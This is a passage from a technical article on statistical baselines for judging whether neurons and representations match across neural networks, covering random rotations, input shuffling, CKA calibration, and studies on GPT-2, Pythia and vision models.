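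A neuron that matches well in one model usually matches well in the others. A neuron's best match in its most similar model exceeded its best match in its least similar model by an average of 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The result for a given neuron therefore depends little on which training run it is compared with, and much more on the cut-off of 0.5, for which Gurnee and colleagues claim no principled basis.

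### What a rotation keeps and what it destroys

A rotation turns the axes of the activation space but leaves the points in place, so only their coordinates change. The distances between the activations of different tokens stay the same, and anything that can be computed from the original layer with a linear formula can be computed from the rotated layer with another. A neuron in the original layer may be near zero on most tokens and large on a few, which makes its activations sparse and skewed. Each coordinate of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 4,096 neurons. Because it adds up many small contributions, its values are usually close to normally distributed, and the sparsity and skew disappear.

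The baseline therefore tests whether the neuron axes are special, not whether the networks have anything in common. If a layer of network B were an exact rotated copy of a layer of network A, the two layers would hold identical information. But A's neurons would match B's neurons no better than they match random mixtures of them, so the excess correlation would be about zero. The excess can be low even when exactly the same directions matter in both networks.

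Gurnee and colleagues describe their null hypothesis as the absence of a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out. There is an obvious reason to expect one in MLP layers, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and applying it to rotated coordinates instead would change what the layer computes.

A shared neuron can have a high excess even if it does something simple. The most common family among the universal neurons was unigram neurons, which fire when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 English letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to that letter on its own. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical categories or topics. Random mixtures rarely isolate a single token, so this baseline doesn't flag matches that depend only on the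 current token.

### How high the baseline is

The height of the baseline follows from a short calculation. Let $\mathbf{c}_i$ be the list of covariances between neuron $i$ and the neurons of one layer in the other network. Let $\Sigma$ be that layer's covariance matrix and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of neuron $i$. A mixture with random weights $\mathbf{r}$ has the correlation

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{\mathbf{r}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}}}$$

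If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the numerator is normal with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mathbf{c}_i\rVert$. The quantity under the root averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, the sum of the variances of the layer's neurons, and stays close to it unless a few directions dominate. The correlations of the mixtures therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about

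$$s_i \approx \frac{\lVert\mathbf{c}_i\rVert}{\sigma_i\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

The best of 98,304 mixtures lies about 4.4 standard deviations out. If $s_i$ is similar in all layers, the baseline is about $4.4\,s_i$.

The formula becomes easier to interpret if we write each covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations:

$$s_i^2 \approx \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\rho_{ij}^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

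The right-hand side is the average squared correlation between neuron $i$ and the layer's real neurons, with more variable neurons given more weight. Mixtures and real neurons are therefore equally correlated with neuron $i$ overall, but the correlation is distributed differently. Correlations with the mixtures follow a bell curve, while most of the correlation with the real neurons may be concentrated in one close counterpart, and excess correlation measures that concentration.

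The formula does not depend on the number of tokens. More text makes the estimates of $\mathbf{c}_i$ and $\Sigma$ more precise, not smaller. The noise level for unrelated neurons, about 0.0004 in this search, would keep falling with more data, but the rotation baseline would not change, because it reflects real correlations between the networks.

The best-match similarity for a randomly rotated layer depends on how evenly the layer uses its directions. Suppose the 4,096 neurons of every layer are uncorrelated and equally variable, and some weighted sum of each layer reproduces neuron $i$ perfectly. Then $s_i$ is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best mixture reaches only about 0.07, because a random rotation almost never produces the right weighted sum.

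A dominant direction changes this. In the table, neuron $i$ has a correlation of 0.5 with one direction in each layer and no correlation with the rest. The middle column gives $s_i$ from the formula. The last column also accounts for the larger variance of mixtures with a large weight on the dominant direction.

| Share of the layer's variance in the dominant direction | $s_i$ | Best of 98,304 mixtures |
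|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

When a quarter of the variance lies in one direction, the best mixture is almost a copy of that direction, and its correlation with neuron $i$ approaches the maximum of 0.5. A very strong response to the first token of every text could produce such a dominant direction. In this situation, the rotation baseline removes the part of a match that any mixture would share if it happened to align with the dominant direction, which a baseline of random vectors can't do.

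Subtracting the rotated layer's best correlation can also remove too much. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text token. If the other model had 105 exact copies of such a neuron in one layer, each with the same variance as the layer's other neurons, the copies would form a fairly strong direction. The best of the layer's 4,096 random mixtures would then have a correlation of about 0.5 with the neuron. A perfect match would have an excess of only about 0.5, right at the threshold, because the other model has so many copies of the neuron.

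### Is the comparison fair to every neuron?

A matrix of random normal numbers is only approximately a rotation. Its rows differ slightly in length and are not exactly at right angles, and the matrix can shrink some directions almost to nothing. This hardly matters for a best-match search. Correlation does not depend on a row's length, and each row's direction is uniformly random, as in a true rotation, so any single mixture has exactly the same null distribution under both methods. The methods differ only in that the rows of a true rotation depend slightly on one another, which barely affects the maximum over thousands of mixtures.

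One random matrix per layer is also enough. The highest similarity among 98,304 mixtures varies by only about 6% between random draws, so repeating the rotation would change few conclusions.

The near-normal shape of the mixtures is a more serious problem. If a neuron is either on or off, and is on for 1% of tokens, no normally distributed variable can have a correlation above 0.27 with it, even one that is highest on exactly the right tokens. If the neuron is on for half of all tokens, the limit is 0.80. A perfect match for the rarer neuron therefore has an excess of at least 0.73, while a neuron whose own activations are normally distributed has no such guarantee. The limit makes no difference when the baseline would be 0.07 anyway, but it does when strong shared directions would otherwise raise the baseline to 0.4, unless one of those directions is itself skewed and makes the mixtures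 skewed too.

One of the main findings in GPT-2 is that the input to a universal neuron's nonlinear function has very high skew and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Gurnee and colleagues found that other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. They interpret the high values as what one would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature. Part of the difference could come from how universality is measured, since a random mixture is a better stand-in for a normally distributed neuron than for a skewed one.

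One reply is that sparse, skewed activations are part of what makes an axis special. If a layer's activations followed a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, no set of axes would stand out. A test for special axes therefore shouldn't hold sparsity fixed, because that would remove part of what the test is meant to detect. But testing whether two neurons agree more than expected from both firing rarely requires a different control. One option is to randomly mix the neurons' inputs before the nonlinear function and set each mixture's cut-off so that it fires as often as a real neuron. The mixtures would then be about as sparse as neurons, and only their directions would be random.

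Subtracting the baseline causes a different distortion, because it can give unequal improvements the same score. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 both give an excess of 0.5, but the second is more impressive. Squaring a correlation gives the share of a neuron's variance that the match accounts for. In the first case this share rises from 1% to 36%, so the real neuron explains about a third of the variance the mixture left unexplained. In the second it rises from 16% to 81%, which is more than three quarters of the remainder. A neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can't reach an excess of 0.5, however good its match.

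The distortion makes the count conservative for neurons with high baselines. This is acceptable for collecting clear examples but less so for comparing models, because a model with stronger dominant directions will seem to have fewer universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues plot the raw and baseline correlations as well as the difference, so readers can see whether a low excess comes from a poor match or a high baseline. Another remedy is to divide the excess by one minus the baseline, which is the largest excess possible. The two cases then score 0.56 and 0.83.

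### A replication at three thresholds

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on five training runs of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens instead of 100 million. They examined the models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full training). The table gives the percentage of neurons whose excess correlation passed each threshold.

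| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of neurons counted as universal grows during training at every threshold, mostly before the halfway point. But it depends heavily on the threshold: at the last checkpoint, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. The share would barely change if a clear gap in similarity separated universal neurons from the rest. The figure of 5.7% therefore mostly reflects the choice of threshold, and choosing one on principle requires the error-rate methods discussed under "When may thousands of matches be declared real?".

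The 5.71% is also higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but the two studies count differently. Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of models separately and then average the four percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's excess over four models before applying the threshold. A neuron with excesses of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 passes in one of the four pairwise comparisons but fails on the average of 0.475. The studies also used different amounts of text and different stages of training, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong.

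More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, while removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them removes more from the model whether or not another network has a counterpart. A comparison with non-universal neurons of equal weight would separate the two explanations. If all the non-universal neurons were removed, the small effect is also surprising, because they make up about 94% of the MLP neurons.

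### Rotation controls in vision, language and the brain

Neuroscientists also dispute whether single neurons carry meaning or only the pattern across a population does. Many standard measures of similarity between brains and networks, including centered kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis, can't settle this because rotating the activations leaves their scores unchanged (Khosla and Williams, 2023). Their paper, *Soft Matching Distance*, introduces a distance that allows relabeling the neurons but not rotating the axes, and that can compare networks of different sizes. With it, they found that the responses of individual units agree above chance even in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks.

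In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used rotation to test how much a network's ability to predict brain activity depends on a few units. They predicted one person's brain scans from the activations of vision models, then refitted the prediction using only the units with the largest weights. They repeated this with randomly rotated activations. Rotation does not change the prediction when all units are included, but when only a few were kept, the original activations predicted the scans better than the rotated ones in many models, though not all.

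Some of these models had special axes even though the layer in question had no nonlinear function at its output, so a nonlinearity there isn't necessary. Vision transformers with the same architecture had more specialized units after training on image–text pairs or without labels than after training to classify labelled images. One leading explanation for special axes, which Robinson and Bonner mention, is that common training algorithms keep separate running statistics for each weight and so treat the existing axes differently from any mixture of them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead attributes special axes to the constraints of the network's task.

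The largest rotation test in language models covers the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes on to the next, rather than the MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with a second training run of the same model and with 11 models from five other families. Using 627 sentences, they chose each unit's best match on one part of the data and scored the match on another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The average difference was 0.021, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. The score fell steadily as they gradually rotated the axes from the original to the random position.

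Random rotation thus preserved more than 90% of the best-match similarity. The 0.25 can't come from selecting lucky pairs, because the scores were computed on sentences not used for matching. The formula for $s_i$ predicts this kind of baseline when two models share strong directions. A researcher who compared 0.27 with a baseline of zero would have attributed almost all of it to matching units, even though random mixtures of units score nearly as high.

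An average difference of 0.021 could still include a few excellent matches. The average would be 0.021 if 3% of the units had an excess of 0.7 and the rest had none, so it doesn't conflict with the 1% to 5% of universal neurons in GPT-2. In the hidden state, sharing an architecture and training data didn't clearly increase the loss from rotation. The two runs of Pythia-160M had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for other pairs, so their extra similarity came from shared directions rather than shared axes.

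de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern with brain scans of people reading the sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation between a location in the brain and its best-matching unit from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They also searched for the rotation that gives the best possible match. The original axes fell well short of it, which is why they call the axes "partially canonical". An upper reference point of this kind helps with the problem of subtraction, because it shows how much of the achievable gain the original axes provide. Robinson and Bonner scale their scores in a similar way, using the layer's principal components (its directions of greatest variance) as the upper reference.

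### Do interpretable neurons imply special axes?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata presents the estimate as a working hypothesis and warns that it depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

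These results don't necessarily conflict with a universal share of 1% to 5%, because they address a different question. de Varda and colleagues distinguish whether an axis recurs across systems from whether it corresponds to an interpretable feature, and either can be true without the other. Two networks could consist entirely of interpretable neurons and still divide features among them differently. Cammarata reports that a small vision network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. If four kinds are equally common, a neuron for one kind has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the general car neuron. Subtracting any positive baseline then puts the pair below the threshold.

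Splitting neurons into poles has a similar effect. Suppose two neurons share a positive role but have unrelated negative roles, and both sides contribute equally to the variance. Their correlation is again about 0.5, even though their positive poles match perfectly. Correlation also depends on when a neuron fires, not on what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Another network might have a separate neuron for each context, and activation correlation would then give a mediocre match even though all three neurons add "John".

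Sparsity is better evidence for special axes within a single model, because a random rotation would destroy it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's expert blocks (7.8%), and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by just 2.9%. After a random rotation of any 4,096 activations, the 320 largest values would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation, so the same cut would discard most of the signal. The small rise in loss therefore suggests that the neuron axes are far from arbitrary.

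That evidence is weaker for small models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, although the largest has about twenty times as many neurons. After a random rotation, the largest 37.9% of the values would still hold about 86% of the squared activation, so the smallest model's result is much weaker evidence about its axes.

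None of this establishes that two networks learn the same axes. The direct test would be to repeat the GPT-2 search on separate training runs of a recent model, with each neuron split into its two poles. Cammarata gives a reason to expect a different result than in GPT-2. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the vision network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If architecture affects neurons this strongly, GPT-2's match rates may not predict those of newer models well.

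## What does shuffling the inputs show?

The permutation null shuffles the inputs of one network but keeps every unit intact, whereas a random rotation mixes the units and keeps the inputs aligned. Any similarity that remains after shuffling comes from chance matches found by searching over many units and from the distribution of the activations. The method therefore gives the chance level for unrelated units and, unlike the formula for random directions, doesn't assume that activations follow a normal distribution.

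### The procedure

Gröger and colleagues developed the method for scores that compare whole layers, but it works for any score. For units it runs as follows.

1. Put network A's activations in one table and network B's in another, with one row per input and one column per unit.
2. Run the matching procedure and compute the score to be reported, such as one unit's best-match similarity, the average over all units or the match rate. Call this score $T_{\text{obs}}$.
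3. Shuffle the rows of B's table. Each row moves as a whole, so every unit keeps its values but in a new order.
4. Run the entire matching procedure again on the shuffled table, including the search for each best match, and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shuffles until there are $K$ shuffled scores $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(K)}$.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

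The numerator counts the exceedances, which are shuffles that scored at least as high as the real order. The added 1s count the real order itself, since it is one of the possible orders. If the networks are unrelated, $T_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ scores. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time, however few inputs there are and whichever score is used.

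The guarantee requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that if the networks are unrelated, reordering the inputs of one of them does not change the joint probability distribution of the two tables. Independent inputs satisfy this assumption, but consecutive tokens in a text do not (see "How should text be shuffled when tokens depend on their neighbours?").

The shuffles also give a chance level on the same scale as the score. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, they sort the 201 scores, including the real one, and use the 191st from the bottom as the chance level. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/201, or about 0.005. In a model with 98,304 neurons, such as GPT-2 medium, about 490 unrelated neurons would reach that minimum by chance, so testing individual neurons takes many more shuffles than testing a single summary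 score.

Shuffling does not change any unit's mean or standard deviation. Over all possible shuffles, the correlation between two units averages 0 and has a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, whatever their activations look like. But the tails of the distribution depend on the activations. In the earlier case of two features that each fire only once, in a sample of 1,000 tokens, one shuffle in a thousand gives a correlation of 1, more than 31 standard deviations from zero. A search through many such features finds perfect matches by luck, and they turn up equally often in searches on shuffled inputs.

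### Why every unit needs the same shuffle

Units within a network resemble one another, and the null distribution has to preserve this. For example, if two unrelated networks each have 1,000 units, in 100 groups of ten identical copies, and are recorded on 101 images, a unit in network A has only 100 distinct candidates in network B. The best of them correlates with it at about 0.25 by chance. If a researcher drew a separate shuffle for each pair of units, the ten copies in a group would no longer have identical correlations with the unit in network A. The search would then have 1,000 distinct candidates, and the chance level would rise to 0.32.

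Separate shuffles also distort the match rate, in the opposite direction. Suppose each unit in A has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, so that 50 of the 1,000 pass on average. Because copies pass or fail together, the count has a standard deviation of about 22. Separate shuffles would make the units pass independently, reducing the standard deviation to about 7. A count of 80 would then seem more than four standard deviations above chance, when it is really less than one and a half above.

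When a search covers several layers of network B, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all of them, because neighbouring layers respond to an input in similar ways.

It is equally important to redo the search for the best match after each shuffle. Shuffling only the activations of the pair already found would compare the best of many correlations with the null distribution for a single one, so nearly every best match would look significant. Every later step that depends on the data, such as discarding weak matches or picking the best layer, also needs to be repeated for each shuffle.

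### Convergence between whole models

Gröger and colleagues used the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model handles images and another text. The evidence was that similarity scores rose with the language model's capability. Gröger and colleagues argue that the greater width and depth of larger models can raise such scores without any convergence.

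The width effect is easiest to see in linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score for whole layers. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two activation tables with each column's mean subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. Luck makes each covariance slightly positive or slightly negative, but all the squares are positive, so they don't cancel. For unrelated units with a variance of 1, each squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$, and a layer pair with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units has $d_x d_y$ of them.

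If both layers have $d$ independent units, the expected CKA of unrelated layers is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Units in real layers are correlated with one another, which lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width.

By contrast, the chance level of mutual nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on layer width. This score is the share of each input's $k$ closest inputs in one layer that are also among its $k$ closest in the other. For unrelated layers it averages $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01.

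The depth effect comes from reporting the most similar pair of layers. If $M$ is the number of layer pairs, and the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of about $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. This has the same form as the chance level for the best of $p$ candidates, since both come from adding up tail probabilities. Between two models with 2 layers each and two with 128, $M$ rises from 4 to 16,384 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows 2.6-fold. The bound holds even when layers are correlated, but in that case the true inflation is smaller. In simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum CKA rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when Gröger and colleagues corrected each layer pair separately before taking the maximum. The rise disappeared only when they recomputed the maximum in every shuffle.

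They report the result as a calibrated score:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{T_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance level from the shuffles, and $T_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A score at or below chance becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. This is the same division suggested above for excess correlation, except that $\tau$ is a high percentile of the null distribution instead of a single baseline draw.

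The test covered 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, with 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well a rotation can superimpose one layer on the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it only fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence in global geometry largely disappears, while agreement about which inputs are close to each other remains. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

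This difference does not show up in the p-values. All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level on both kinds of score, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. Models that process the same material nearly always score significantly above this null, which is the weakest one, so the size of the calibrated score is more informative than the p-value.

Even the surviving agreement is weak evidence of shared units, because a layer and its rotated copy agree perfectly on every neighbour.

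### Calibrating before or after the maximum

Two later papers dispute the conclusion about global geometry. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of the calibration steps can make the trend disappear. Gröger and colleagues take the maximum over layer pairs before calibrating, so the real and shuffled maxima may come from different layers.

If scores are calibrated after taking the maximum, the pair of layers with the highest chance level can determine how much is subtracted from another pair's score. For example, one pair might have a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.30. The maximum is 0.40, from the first pair, but the shuffled maximum is about 0.30, from the second. Calibrating after the maximum gives (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.14. Calibrating each pair first gives 0.33 and 0.07,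 so the maximum is 0.33.

Shi and colleagues show that the average CKA over all shuffles of a layer pair is exactly the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, divided by $n-1$, where effective dimension is the earlier $d_{\text{eff}}$ applied to a layer's activations. They could therefore predict the threshold for a pair of models from each model's activations alone. As they expected, the threshold followed the largest chance level among the layer pairs. They also measured how the maximum CKA with vision models changed with model size in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between maximum CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

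| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its CKA grew by 0.024 each time the model's size doubled, while the threshold grew by only 0.0063. In the other three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

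Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend for LLaMA-1 would keep its sign when calibration came before taking the maximum, but it came out at −0.88. The order of the steps is therefore not the whole explanation. The evidence is also weak because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contribute only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

CKA with its chance bias removed averages 0 over shuffles for every layer pair, so calibration should have little effect on its trend. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in any family, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues measured trends by model size within families, while Gröger and colleagues ranked all the language models together by performance. Still, with 1,024 inputs, the debiased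 score of a single layer pair has a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 across shuffles. A correction of that size would have a large effect only if the scores themselves were very small.

In the other reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) also calibrate after taking the maximum, but they apply the calibration to different measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways: it is local, and it ignores exact distances. To separate the two, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common is a global measure that ignores distances. This similarity remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. Both local and global similarity weakened when the distances also had to agree. They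 conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues question how global this measure is. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their data these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. Most of the tree overlap therefore repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours.

The dispute also applies to matching units, because candidates differ in their chance levels there too. Under shuffling, a few rarely active features may produce most of the highest correlations, which would raise the threshold for a match between two frequently active features. One solution is to convert each similarity into a rank within its own null distribution, then take the best rank in the real data and in every shuffle. This gives each candidate its own chance level and still accounts for the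 search over candidates. Gröger and colleagues' proof covers this method because the guarantee holds for any score computed the same way on the real and shuffled data.

### A test with 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* applies a shuffled baseline to individual features. It covers 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, the researchers computed how similarly its second-to-last layer represents each pair of photographs, then approximated the resulting table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, a dimension for animals would give high weights to photographs of animals.

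The researchers compare two dimensions from different models by the squared cosine between their lists of weights. For each pair of models, they match the 50 dimensions one-to-one to maximize total similarity. A dimension's universality score is its average calibrated similarity to its matches in the other 161 models.

Calibration matters here even though there are few candidates and many photographs. Weights are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions have a positive cosine. If one dimension is active on a share $q_1$ of the photographs and another on a share $q_2$, with equal weights wherever they are active, their expected cosine is $\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$ and its square is about $q_1 q_2$. The chance level for the squared cosine is therefore 0.25 when both dimensions are active on half the photographs and 0.01 when both are active on a tenth. In the second case, searching through 50 such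 candidates raises it only to about 0.013, so density affects the chance level far more than the size of the search does. A shuffle accounts for density automatically because each dimension keeps its weights.

The researchers shuffled the order of the photographs for the partner model 1,000 times and redid the assignment each time. For each dimension, they took the 95th percentile of the shuffled similarities as the threshold $a$. The calibrated similarity is $(s-a)/(1-a)$, where $s$ is the original similarity, and negative values are set to 0. The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Even identical models would not reach 1, because the decomposition depends on its random starting point. Repeated decompositions of the same model had a median score of 0.84 when compared with each other, and the highest universality score is 64% of this more realistic maximum.

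The earlier score of 0.030 for random noise is surprising because calibration should have brought it close to 0. Setting negative values to 0 raises the average, but by far too little to explain this score. Only about 5% of chance scores exceed the threshold, most of them narrowly, so if chance scores are roughly normal, the effect is about 2% of their standard deviation. A more likely cause is that the published formula gives each dimension a single threshold for all partner models. A partner model with unusually dense dimensions can then regularly score above the threshold without sharing any content. Whatever the cause, 0.03 is a safer floor than 0 for these scores. This makes little difference to a dimension at 0.54, but it matters for the weakest models. Among networks that each learned a single visual task, such as removing noise from images, the lowest group averaged only 0.05.

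The photographs also do not fully satisfy the exchangeability assumption, because the 12 photographs of one kind of object are not independent. For a dimension that responds to whole categories, the number of independent observations is closer to 1,854 than to 22,248, so shuffling single photographs makes the null distribution too narrow. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling whole groups when the data are grouped. In the example with dimensions active on a tenth of the photographs, this would raise the chance level from 0.013 to about 0.02. The correction is again small compared with the highest scores but not with the lowest.

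Human ratings and brain data, which were not part of the matching, support the high scores. Human raters found no interpretable content in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Models with higher average universality also predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. The most universal dimensions mostly represented kinds of objects, such as animals or food. In language models, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches were mainly features for single tokens.

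The median score of 0.22 is harder to interpret because it is no higher than the earlier figure for untrained networks compared with each other. But untrained networks scored near the floor when compared with trained ones, so the dimensions that trained models share don't seem to be the ones that networks have before training.

As with the neighbour scores, a universality score can be high even if the networks have no neurons in common. The dimensions are derived from distances between photographs, so a randomly rotated layer would produce exactly the same dimensions, which makes the random-rotation baseline uninformative here.

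### Shuffling the units instead of the inputs

Shuffling the columns of an activation table, unlike shuffling its rows, only changes the order in which the units are listed. It doesn't change the largest number in each row of the similarity matrix or the highest total that a one-to-one assignment can reach, because every pairing of units is still available. If the researcher redoes the matching after the shuffle, this baseline equals the real score, and the improvement over it is zero however similar the two networks are.

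In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) include such a baseline in a short research plan. They propose to train SAEs on language models that each learned a single language, run translations of the same sentences through them, and pair features one-to-one by activation correlation. The first of their three baselines, "random feature assignment", shuffles the feature columns of one model before matching. Taken literally, this baseline would reproduce the real alignment score.

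The name could also mean that the shuffled order itself determines the pairs, with no search for the best match. The baseline would then be the average correlation of randomly chosen pairs, which is usually close to 0. That baseline is too easy to beat, because only the real score benefits from a search.

The third baseline matches a model to a copy of itself with the features in a different order. Every active feature should have a correlation of 1 with its match, so this baseline gives the highest possible score rather than a chance level, and it checks that the matching code works.

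Of Zhou and Salhan's baselines, only the second, which shuffles the sentences of one model, is a permutation null. It is particularly useful here because translated sentences are much scarcer than ordinary text. With 1,000 sentences and tens of thousands of candidate features, correlations above 0.1 can arise by chance. But this baseline would not separate shared grammar from shared surface content. Zhou and Salhan expect to find features for punctuation and numerals in every language, and these would score well above the shuffled baseline, because a year mentioned in one sentence usually appears in all its translations.

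## How should text be shuffled when tokens depend on their neighbours?

Tokens in a text are not exchangeable, because each one shares a topic, a language and a style with its neighbours. The permutation null requires exchangeable tokens, so shuffling single tokens makes the null distribution too narrow, and unrelated units look like matches.

### Why the order of tokens matters

Suppose a feature in network A fires throughout legal contracts, and an unrelated feature in network B fires throughout texts with numbered paragraphs. If the sample contains one long contract with numbered paragraphs, that single coincidence makes both features fire on thousands of the same tokens. A single-token shuffle breaks up this overlap, so the features seem to agree far more than chance allows.

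Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this kind of persistence in standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whenever a feature fired, they tracked the model's hidden state along that feature's decoder vector over the next tokens. The signal stayed above its average for some time. It faded faster in control texts spliced together from sentences of different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The duration varied widely between features, so no single correction will suit a whole dictionary. When they trained SAEs that learn a separate timescale for each feature, most features were fast and a small minority were slow.

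Position in the text matters too. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself $k$ steps later. In the language models they studied, it differed between early and late positions, and the activations occupied more dimensions as the text went on. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector, although any 500 vectors would account for some of it. Single units can also depend on position. For example, some universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to the beginning-of-text token, so two of them agree whatever the text is.

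### How many independent observations does a text contain?

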